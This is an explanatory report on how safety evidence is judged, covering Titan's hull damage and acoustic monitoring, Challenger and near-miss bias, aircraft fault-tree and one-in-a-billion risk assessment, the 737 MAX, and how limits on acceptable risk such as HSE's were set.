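### The loud bang and the strain readings

On 15 July 2022, people inside Titan heard a loud bang as it rose from the Titanic. Its sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in some strain readings, which measure how much the hull deforms under load. OceanGate told staff and passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. After looking at the data, the chief executive told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens," according to the NTSB. Titan then made three more dives, two of them to the Titanic, and came back safely each time.

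In an undamaged hull, strain rises in proportion to depth. The NTSB found that this was true of Titan up to and including the dive with the bang, but that on the next three dives some gauges responded differently near the surface. The Canadian investigators compared how quickly strain rose with depth at a gauge on top of the cylinder during two dives to the same depth, one on 5 August 2021 and the other in 2022, four days after the bang. The overall rates for the two dives were almost identical. Between 10 and 300 metres, however, the rate was 21% above the dive's overall rate in 2021 and 98% above it in 2022. Between 300 and 600 metres, it was 8.5% above the overall rate in 2021 and 29% above it in 2022.

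That pattern fits a hull whose layers have separated. Near the surface, the layers can move independently, but at greater depth the water presses them together and they behave like one wall again. The separated hull is less able to resist buckling, even though the readings at depth look normal. OceanGate missed the change partly because it plotted strain against time. Plotting strain against depth, the standard way to study how a material responds to load, makes the change easy to see.

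The investigators disagree slightly about what changed the readings. The NTSB thinks the hull's layers probably separated at the time of the bang. It also found worn adhesive on a recovered piece of the innermost layer, which shows that this layer had been rubbing against the next one before the implosion. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says nobody can tell whether the bang caused the change, because OceanGate did not thoroughly inspect the hull afterwards. Either way, the hull had changed, and OceanGate should have stopped diving until it knew why.

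More damage probably followed. The strain readings did not change further on the last deep dive of 2022, yet the hull failed the next summer at a depth it had passed many times. Between those dives, it spent more than six months outdoors in St. John's, where any water inside the carbon fibre could have frozen and expanded. A ship then towed it more than 2,900 nautical miles. On Titan's second-to-last dive, according to the Marine Board of Investigation, swells slammed it against its launch platform for about 45 minutes with people inside.

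A study for the Canadian investigators found that towing alone would probably not have harmed a sound hull, but it did not consider one that was already damaged. OceanGate had never studied how freezing or towing would affect the hull, so it had no data that could show whether towing had harmed it.

### Why listening to the hull was not enough

When a contractor asked OceanGate about fatigue modelling, the company replied that its acoustic monitoring would detect damage as it happened. Carbon fibres make a noise when they break, and eight sensors inside the hull counted the louder noises. According to a former director of engineering, 30 of these in one dive would turn the display yellow and 50 would turn it red, when the pilot had to abandon the dive.

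The idea was reasonable, and engineers had used acoustic monitoring on composite structures before. But it could protect people only if a failing hull made enough noise to trigger the alarm, early enough for those inside to escape. Surfacing from the depth of the Titanic and getting out of the craft took at least three and a half hours. The only way to find out whether the warning would come in time was to load hulls of the same kind until they failed, with the sensors running and nobody aboard.

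OceanGate instead set the alarm levels using noise from its cracked first hull and from scale models, all made differently from the second hull. In its earlier tests, strain readings usually became irregular before a failure, but the depth at which this began and the time left before failure varied between tests.

OceanGate said its first hull had shown that monitoring could work, but that is at most one success. The formula for safe trips also applies to alarms. If an alarm has given enough warning in one failure out of one, the chance that it will miss the next could be as high as 95%. After ten successes in ten failures, it could still be 26%. To show that an alarm misses fewer than 1 failure in 100, a company would have to break 299 hulls, with enough warning each time. No submersible builder could afford that, so monitoring can add protection to a hull whose lifetime is known from tests,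 but it cannot make up for not knowing the lifetime.

The system also had more ordinary faults. Three of the eight sensors recorded no acoustic events on any of the 2022 dives for which data survive. The count restarted from zero on every dive and excluded noises at the surface, and the display had no audible alarm. On the dives after the bang, the sensors never picked up enough noise to trigger a warning.

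Nobody knows what the display showed on the last dive, because the implosion destroyed the data. A message that the crew had dropped two weights reached the support ship about five seconds before the hull failed. If the crew dropped them in response to an alarm, the alarm came hours too late. The Marine Board of Investigation regards dropping the weights as the normal way to slow the descent, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada considers the drop earlier than normal and does not know the reason for it.

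### How survived warnings come to look like safety

OceanGate treated the dives after the bang as a test the hull had passed. NASA had made a similar mistake before Challenger. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings in the Shuttle's solid rockets, which the designers had never intended. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. Since experiments had shown that a ring would not fail until a cut was a full radius deep, NASA claimed a safety factor of three.

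In his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman compared this to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the bridge's normal load, the bridge has failed to do what its designers intended, and nobody knows how deep the next crack will be. The uncracked two-thirds of the beam does not show a safety factor of three. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote. NASA had fitted a formula to the erosion data, but some measurements were twice what it predicted.

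He also described how flight reviewers came to accept a known risk because earlier flights had survived it, and compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player has an 83% chance of surviving the first shot and, if he does, the same chance of surviving the next.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how careful people could come to reason this way. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she traced the O-ring problem back to the second Shuttle flight, in 1981. Each time engineers found unexpected damage, they analysed it, gave reasons why it was tolerable and kept flying. Damage that had once counted as a departure from the design became normal, and they judged the next case against this new standard. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that most of those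 involved were following NASA's rules, so stricter obedience would not have prevented the accident.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes a related pattern at companies short of money. They can easily measure the savings from a shortcut but not the safety they give up. If nothing goes wrong, they judge the latest change a success and lose sight of how far all the changes together have taken them from the original design.

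Experiments suggest that near misses can have this effect even on people who know the danger. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, 2008) describes a study in which participants rated the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but in one the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck. Participants' ratings of the manager after the lucky escape were much closer to those after the success than to those after the failure.

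In another exercise, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through dangerous weather. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage were more willing to continue, although everyone had the same figures for the danger. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the risk feel smaller. The effect may not be entirely an error, because a participant who distrusted the figures could reasonably have taken some comfort from the earlier drives. A decision in an exercise, with no lives at stake, is also only moderate evidence of what an engineer would do before a launch.

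A near miss should usually make people more worried. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hull has a 10% chance of being damaged. A sound hull makes a loud bang on 1 dive in 1,000, and a damaged one on 1 in 20. A damaged hull also has a 1 in 10 chance of imploding on each dive. On its next dive, the craft makes a loud bang but returns safely. If the company records only that the craft came back, its estimate of the chance of damage should fall from 10% to 9%. If it also records the bang, the estimate should rise to 83%.

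Warnings are also far more common than disasters, so they provide evidence sooner. The Rogers Commission found that seven of the 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster had heat damage to O-rings in the type of joint that later failed. The damage occurred on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. This pattern suggested a link between cold weather and O-ring damage before any shuttle had been lost.

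A noise or a scorched seal doesn't always mean that disaster is close, and an operator that stopped for good at each one would never fly or dive. Carbon fibre makes some noise under load even when the structure is sound. But the operator has to find the cause before the next trip, and making another trip is a poor way to look for it. If a damaged hull has a 90% chance of surviving one more dive, a safe return is almost no evidence that the hull is undamaged.

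### When safe trips are good evidence

Past success is still some evidence of safety. Titan's tank tests and early dives were evidence that the hull could reach the Titanic, which many engineers might have doubted after the scale models failed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that a longer run without failures can support a lower estimate of risk, even for someone who doubts that the tests are independent and alike. Feynman used the record of earlier rockets to estimate the Shuttle's risk.

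Safe trips are strong evidence that a craft is safe if a dangerous one would probably have failed during them. This requires about three times as many trips as would be expected to produce one disaster at the level of risk in question. The trips must also have been at least as demanding as the next one. A hundred safe dives to 4,000 metres are good evidence that a dive to 3,800 metres will be safe, but a hundred dives to 30 metres are not.

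Where parts wear out, the record should come from craft that have had more use than the one about to carry passengers. A thousand safe deep dives in an old hull can be evidence that a younger hull of the same design is safe, provided the builder can make the two alike and inspect both for damage. A young hull's record doesn't show whether an old hull is still safe.

Operators have to look for damage as well as count deaths. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. Unlike an implosion, a separation between layers inside a wall 12.7 centimetres thick would have been easy for OceanGate to overlook.

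Airlines come close to meeting all of these conditions. They make millions of similar flights, inspect their aircraft between them and investigate faults even when nobody is hurt. Titan's record met few of the conditions, and it was shorter than it looked, because only two of the 13 dives to the Titanic came after the bang. Two safe dives leave an upper limit of 78% on the risk of failure per dive. The hull's first deep dive after the winter outdoors and the long tow was the one that destroyed it.

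## How engineers argue for failure rates too low to observe

Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must persuade regulators that any system failure able to destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Test flights total only a few thousand hours, too few to observe a rate that low. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 per hour. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of parts that break more often.

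### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators worked towards the figure in the 1960s, while setting standards for Concorde, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). They put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight-hours. They also estimated, roughly, that failures in aircraft systems such as the controls and hydraulics caused a tenth of these accidents, so systems on the new aircraft should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved laborious. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

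1 in a million × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a higher accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. In this account too, systems caused a tenth of accidents, or about four per 10 million hours, and regulators chose a target of one per 10 million hours as an improvement. The target therefore demanded a fourfold gain in safety on Vincent's account, while on the FAA's it held Concorde to the existing standard. Both accounts assume 100 failure conditions.

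The limit is loose for an aircraft as a whole. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, system failures alone would cause one catastrophe in 5 million two-hour flights (100 × 2 in a billion per flight). From 2021 to 2025, airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from all causes, including weather and pilot error. So either airliners have far fewer than 100 such conditions, or most of the conditions are much rarer than the limit.

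The FAA says that its numbers "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Each number applies to one failure condition at a time, and a design that meets it is still unacceptable if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The written standard is that a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it in the entire life of all aircraft of that type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of seeing a failure with a rate of one in a billion per hour. That rate roughly meets the written standard for a single condition, but with 100 such conditions the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average.

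### The scale of severity

Engineers begin by listing how each function of the aircraft could fail and judging how bad the result would be. Failures with worse results have to be rarer.

| Class | Effect | Highest permitted chance per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
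| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too stretched to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

These limits are approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated rate of up to three in a billion for a catastrophic condition, because data on how often parts fail are rarely precise. The choice of class can matter much more than the precision of the calculation. Engineers choose the class by judgement, with the help of tests and simulators, and each step in the table changes the limit by a factor of 100. If they classify a catastrophic failure as "major", the limit they apply is 10,000 times too high.

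To prevent catastrophic failures, engineers must also assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and design the aircraft to survive. The only exceptions are failures so implausible that any experienced person would agree they won't happen, and the FAA does not allow anyone to use a probability to argue for an exception. The rule protects people when a reliability estimate is wrong. If a manufacturer believes that a bolt fails once in 10 billion hours and is wrong by a factor of a million, the bolt's failure need not kill anyone, because the aircraft can fly without it.

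### A fault tree with numbers

If no single failure can destroy the aircraft, a catastrophe requires at least two. A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it, until it reaches parts with known failure rates. Engineers multiply the probabilities of the failures in each combination, then add the results.

The FAA gives an example for a 2.5-hour flight. This report uses letters in place of the FAA's part numbers. Parts A to E fail during the flight, while parts V to Z have hidden faults that nobody notices until the next check.

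| Combination | Calculation | Chance per billion flights |
|---|---|---|
| A fails while V is present | 1 in 4 million × 1 in 250 | 1.00 |
| B fails while W is present | 1 in 20,000 × 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 |
| C fails while W is present | 1 in 40,000 × 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 |
| C fails while X is present | 1 in 40,000 × 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 |
| B and D both fail | 1 in 20,000 × 1 in 400,000 | 0.13 |
| B fails while V and Y are present | 1 in 20,000 × 1 in 250 × 1 in 2,000 | 0.10 |
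| E fails while Z is present | 1 in 615,000 × 1 in a million | 0.002 |

The total is about 2.2 per billion flights, or 0.9 per billion hours, which is within the limit. The FAA still counts this design as unacceptable, for two reasons. First, mechanics check for fault V only every 1,000 hours, by which time it has a 1 in 250 chance of being present, and the rule allows no more than 1 in 1,000. Second, parts B and C are too unreliable. When fault W is present, a failure of either part is catastrophic. B fails once in 50,000 hours and C once in 100,000, so their combined failure rate is about three times what the rule permits. Checking for V every 250 hours would solve the first problem and cut the largest entry in the table to a quarter. Fixing the second problem would require more reliable parts or a way to remove fault W.

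Hidden faults are easy to underestimate because the danger depends on how long they go undetected as well as how often they arise. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* gives the example of a fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. The fleet makes 70 flights in that state if mechanics check for the fault every 10 flights, and 70,000 if they check every 10,000. The article also argues that the FAA garbled its formula for averaging such risks when it revised its guidance in 2024, so that anyone following the steps as written would get no definite answer. Manufacturers can still propose the older formula, which European regulators use.

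### When one cause breaks both parts

Multiplying probabilities in a fault tree is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two hydraulic pumps, each of which fails on 1 flight in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on 1 flight in 10 billion. But if 1 in 100 of each pump's failures comes from dirty fluid that ruins both pumps at once, both fail on about 1 flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often. Adding a third pump on the same fluid would barely reduce the real risk, even though the calculated risk would become far smaller.

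The FAA lists many such causes, including fires, leaking fluids, a shared power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems and a maintenance mistake. To guard against them, it treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Dirty fluid that could ruin both pumps would then break the single-failure rule, whatever its probability. To find common causes, engineers study which parts lie close together in each area of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a bird strike or a burst tyre could damage, and which design or maintenance errors could affect several parts. These studies depend on someone thinking of the cause. The early Shuttle assessments, for example, missed the falling foam that destroyed Columbia.

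Duplicating software doesn't protect against mistakes in it, because every copy contains the same ones. Engineers have therefore tried having separate teams write different versions, which vote on each output. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. But if a shared mistake makes them fail together once in 10 million hours, the system will fail more than 300 times as often as calculated. Testing the system for 100 years would probably not reveal the shared mistake.

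Experiments give good reason to expect shared mistakes. In the best known, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than if the versions had failed independently. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle correctly. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a difficult one, so another version is more likely to fail too, even if the teams did not copy each other or think alike. Using several versions did improve reliability in experiments, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Those programs failed often enough to study, but no experiment of practical length could measure how often much more reliable programs fail together.

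### Why testing cannot confirm the answer

Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see it fail once, if its chance of failing on a ten-hour mission were one in a billion. With ten copies running at once, the average wait would be 114,155 years, and with 10,000 copies it would still be 114 years. A precise estimate of the failure rate would require many more failures than one.

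Success is no quicker to prove. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for *T* hours without failing, should put the chance of its running for another *t* hours at

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, and a 1 in 501 chance of failing on the next two-hour flight. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without a failure. All the world's commercial jets together would take about 13 years to fly a billion hours at their 2025 pace, and no manufacturer can wait that long before selling a new model.

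Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one program's early faults and found that testers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

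Computers have become much faster since the early 1990s, so engineers can now run very long tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits of testing and reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system. But as simulated hours increase, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator behaves like the real world and whether the testers can recognise a wrong answer. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful and argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all.

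Regulators therefore rely on how the manufacturer developed a complex system. The more serious a failure would be, the more rigorously the manufacturer has to write down requirements, check the design against them and track errors. The usual one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults, so a calculation can satisfy it without covering them. Littlewood and Strigini summed up this approach as demanding a very low probability of failure, admitting that nobody can prove it, and accepting other, insufficient evidence instead. Some people called that a caricature. Airlines' safety record is a fair reply to the criticism, since modern jets contain a lot of software and rarely crash, but that record accumulated only after the jets were already carrying passengers.

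### When the analysis is wrong

Any calculated risk assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the analysis can matter more than the answer. The full probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

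In one example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance of disaster from a flawed report, a thousand times the reported risk. Making the report's calculation more precise would not help, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

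The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked papers as closely as the leading journals do. They also note that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on it. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. An argument with 30 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, has a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. A safety assessment for an airliner has many more steps, though several people check them.

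A flaw in the argument for a moderate risk could mean that the real risk is higher or lower, but almost any correction to one in a billion has to be upwards. Ord and colleagues, writing about dangers to all of humanity, say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of something like a house fire is not worth this kind of analysis. For airlines it would be, because an extra one in a million per flight would multiply today's rate of fatal accidents by six or seven.

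Each safe flight gives airlines evidence that the engineers' analysis was right, a protection that does not exist for a disaster that can happen only once. Suppose engineers calculate that a failure condition will destroy a new type of aircraft on 2 flights in a billion, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they have made a serious mistake and the real figure is 1 in 100,000. Before the first flight, the combined risk is about 1 in 10 million, or 50 times the calculated one. If the fleet then makes a million flights without such an accident, the chance that they made the mistake falls below one in a million, and the calculated figure is reasonable again. Early passengers carry most of the risk of a bad analysis, and that includes every passenger on a submersible that makes a dozen deep dives in two summers.

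### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

A single failure should not have been able to do this, but Boeing had classed unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", so neither the single-failure rule nor the one-in-a-billion limit applied. That classification depended on pilots recognising the problem quickly and correcting it, in which case the malfunction would only require some effort from them.

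The NTSB examined this reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) and said that the pilots in both crashes did not respond as the assessment had assumed. Several simultaneous alarms and warnings added to their workload and did not lead them straight to the right procedure. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to that combination. FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about pilots' responses without clearly telling them to consider several alerts together.

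The probability of pilot error is a weak point in the method. The FAA still does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, engineers may assume that the crew responds correctly, which in effect sets the chance of crew error to zero. The 2024 guidance does put more weight on pilots' response times and on what happens if they react late or not at all. A modest error rate would greatly change the result. If a malfunction happens as often as the limit for major failures allows, once in 100,000 hours, and 1 crew in 100 fails to deal with it, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures.

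After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines on 7 November 2018 to give crews instructions for handling the malfunction. It then estimated that the flight control system, if left unchanged, could cause 15 fatal accidents over the fleet's service life, FlightGlobal reported when a US House committee released the analysis. The FAA also concluded that 99 of 100 crews could follow its directive and react correctly within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). It finished the analysis in December 2018 and let the aircraft keep flying. Its head, Steve Dickson, later defended that decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was enough, Aerospace America reported.

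Fifteen crashes would be spread over many flight hours, but the rate would still be well above the standard for a new aircraft. The estimate assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft, according to PBS's *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix*. If each flew 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, about the usage in Littlewood and Strigini's example, the fleet would fly about 475 million hours. Fifteen crashes would then mean one in about 32 million hours, about 30 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

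Even that estimate was probably far too optimistic. With fewer than 400 of the aircraft flying before the second crash, a rate of one crash per 32 million hours gives about a 1.5% chance of another crash in the four and a half months after the first. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but its estimate was much more likely wrong. A National Academies committee later recommended broad improvements to the FAA's method. One critic complained that the agency had refused to discuss the data it had used for the MAX with the committee, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

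The MAX shows how an assumption about people can keep safety rules from applying. A correct classification would have brought in rules that forbid relying on one sensor, so the case does not show that fault trees are useless. Crews often survive malfunctions, so service experience can expose such assumptions before anyone dies. But Vincent points out that the industry has no systematic process for checking, throughout an aircraft's life, whether the assumptions in its safety assessment still hold.

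### How submersible builders argue for safety

A pressure hull cannot meet the single-failure rule, because a collapse at depth kills everyone inside and no spare hull can take over. Main aircraft structures pose a similar problem. Instead of applying the analysis described above to their strength, the FAA requires manufacturers to show that the structure resists fatigue and can tolerate some damage. Builders of classed submersibles argue that their hulls are safe in much the same way, using safety factors, pressure tests, limits on use and independent inspection.

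Engineers can't work out the probability of failure from a safety factor unless they know how much hulls vary in strength. Suppose a design is on average 1.5 times as strong as it needs to be at its greatest depth, and the strength of individual hulls follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10% of the average, about 1 hull in 2,300 is too weak for its first full-depth dive. If it is 20%, about 1 in 21 is too weak. Doubling the variation makes failure roughly a hundred times as likely, even though the safety factor is the same. Builders know fairly well how steel and titanium vary. OceanGate's hand-finished carbon fibre varied so much that samples from one hull gave very different results, and lowering the required factor to 1.25 left less margin for weak hulls.

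A pressure test catches weak hulls. If the builder in this example tests each hull to 1.25 times its greatest working load, about 1 in 21 will fail even with the smaller variation, and every hull that passes will have been strong enough on the day of the test. A fault tree can't provide such direct evidence about a particular craft. But the test doesn't detect damage that it causes or that comes later. Titan's second hull passed four tank tests and still failed after two summers of diving.

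Engineers guard against wear by limiting how long a part is used. They load samples until they break, then retire the real part well before it reaches that age. The National Academies' *System Safety Issues*, a 1990 chapter on tourist submersibles, lists acrylic windows as a limited-life part that operators need to replace on schedule. Such a limit is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and it may not hold if the part has been exposed to something the samples were not, such as a collision or a winter of freezing and thawing.

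Classification adds outside inspectors, who have no stake in the builder's schedule and return to examine the craft in service. They can catch the builder's mistakes and poor workmanship. Classification works less well for a new material, because the rules come from experience with older ones. It also depends on operators following the rules. The committee behind the 1990 chapter found some tourist submersibles operating with exceptions to class rules or Coast Guard guidelines, and nobody could produce documents explaining why the exceptions were safe.

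The same committee wanted submersible builders to adopt more of the aviation approach. The US Coast Guard required tourist submersibles to be at least as safe as surface vessels of similar size and service, but it had no procedure for measuring whether they were. A fault-tree study for the Coast Guard had found problems that existing rules did not seem to cover adequately, including the need for fire detection and for backups to several systems. The committee recommended a detailed hazard analysis of each design, especially of single failures that could cause a catastrophe. It advised builders to rely on rigorous tests, inspections and procedures where they could not eliminate such a failure.

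Fault trees suit batteries, ballast and life support, which consist of many replaceable parts with known failure rates and can have backups. Strength tests and limits on use suit the hull. OceanGate could have included hull collapse in a fault tree for Titan, but it had no failure rate for that event.

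## Where limits on acceptable risk come from

Even a perfect estimate of a craft's risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable. People have set limits by looking at the risks the public already lives with, by setting a maximum risk, by weighing the cost of safety against its benefits, and by capping accidents that kill many people at once. These methods can give very different limits for the same craft.

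### What people already accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to find the limit on acceptable risk. In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, he argued that society had reached, by trial and error, acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes. If so, the dangers people live with show how much danger they will accept. Researchers call this the revealed preferences approach.

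Starr measured risk in deaths per person per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. He concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make about eight times the risk acceptable. People seemed to judge other risks by comparing them with the death rate from disease. The factor of 1,000 became a cornerstone of later risk criteria, according to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*.

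Starr classed commercial aviation as an involuntary risk. On the average US airline flight from 1992 to 2001, each passenger's risk of death was 79 in a billion. Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times more risk when it is voluntary, so a voluntary trip of the same length and benefit could carry a risk of about 79 in a million, or 1 in 12,700.

That answer depends on a factor supported by very little data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined Starr's figures and found only four points on the involuntary curve: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily. With the other three points alone, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit. For voluntary activities, the best fit was the 1.8 power. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the gap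 between them varies with the benefit, and no single factor describes it.

Moving one point could also change a curve completely. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much production would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the utilities' own output. Starr had derived the third-power rule partly by comparing miners' pay with accident rates. But miners earn most of their wages for the work rather than the danger, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as basic pay, the relationship became roughly a straight line. They acknowledged that Starr had stated his doubts, and were more worried about people who cited his results without mentioning them.

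People can live with a risk without accepting it, because they may not know how large it is or may have no alternative, so better data would not have fixed the whole problem. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. *How safe is safe enough?* (1978) describes their survey of 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies. Participants rated risks by giving the least deadly item a 10 and scoring the others in proportion, and they rated benefits in a similar way. They then said how many times safer each item would have to be to become acceptable, or how many times riskier it could get and still be acceptable. They also rated each item's risk on nine characteristics, such as how voluntary, new or dreaded it was.

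The participants saw little relationship between the current risks of these activities and their benefits, and they thought most of the risks were too high, which is evidence against Starr's idea that society had already found the right balance. They were, however, willing to accept more risk from more beneficial activities. The risk they would accept also depended on whether it was voluntary, familiar and controllable. A dive to the Titanic is voluntary, which on Starr's account would justify a high risk. But the danger is unfamiliar and passengers can't control it, and both factors lower the risk people say they will accept.

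The survey is more useful as evidence against Starr's assumption than as a basis for new limits. Its 76 respondents all belonged to a civic group, so they represent the public poorly, and they could ask for more safety without giving anything up for it.

A regulator can also borrow a limit from a similar activity, as the US Coast Guard did when it held tourist submersibles to the standard of surface vessels. Because that standard was hard to measure, the National Academies committee suggested that the Coast Guard might need a rule easier to check, such as requiring that no single failure or human error could cause a catastrophe.

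### Fixed yearly limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, published the best-known numerical limits after a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives the reasons for each limit.

| Chance of death per year | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Highest tolerable risk for workers | About the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted |
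| 1 in 10,000 | Highest tolerable risk to the public from a large industrial plant | Ten times lower than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave |

HSE distinguishes a "tolerable" risk from an "acceptable" one. People live with a tolerable risk to get a benefit, and they expect someone to keep reducing it. They are prepared to take an acceptable risk more or less as it is.

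HSE drew heavily on revealed preferences to set its limits. It based the limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risks that miners, roofers and offshore oil workers already faced, and noted that fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE also considered what industry could achieve. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for people living near a new nuclear station. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for those stations, where it was broadly achievable, but kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general.

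Most industries meet the limits easily. In 1999–2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 for British workers in farming, forestry and related industries and 1 in 21,438 in construction, according to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which HSE concedes that "these limits rarely bite". A company may then treat a limit meant as a last resort as if it were a target, and consider itself safe once it has met it. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the risk consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises such targets.

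HSE calls the numbers guidelines and does not always follow them. The risk of death from domestic gas in Britain averaged 1 in 1.51 million a year in the late 1990s, which is below the broadly acceptable level. HSE took enforcement action anyway, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and their tenants bore the risk.

The limits were also never meant for risks people choose for themselves. HSE's comparison table puts the risk of five hours' solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 a year, or about 1 in 5,200 per weekend, and no HSE limit forbids it. A passenger falls somewhere between a climber and a neighbour of a chemical plant, because passengers choose the trip but not how the craft is designed or how well it is maintained.

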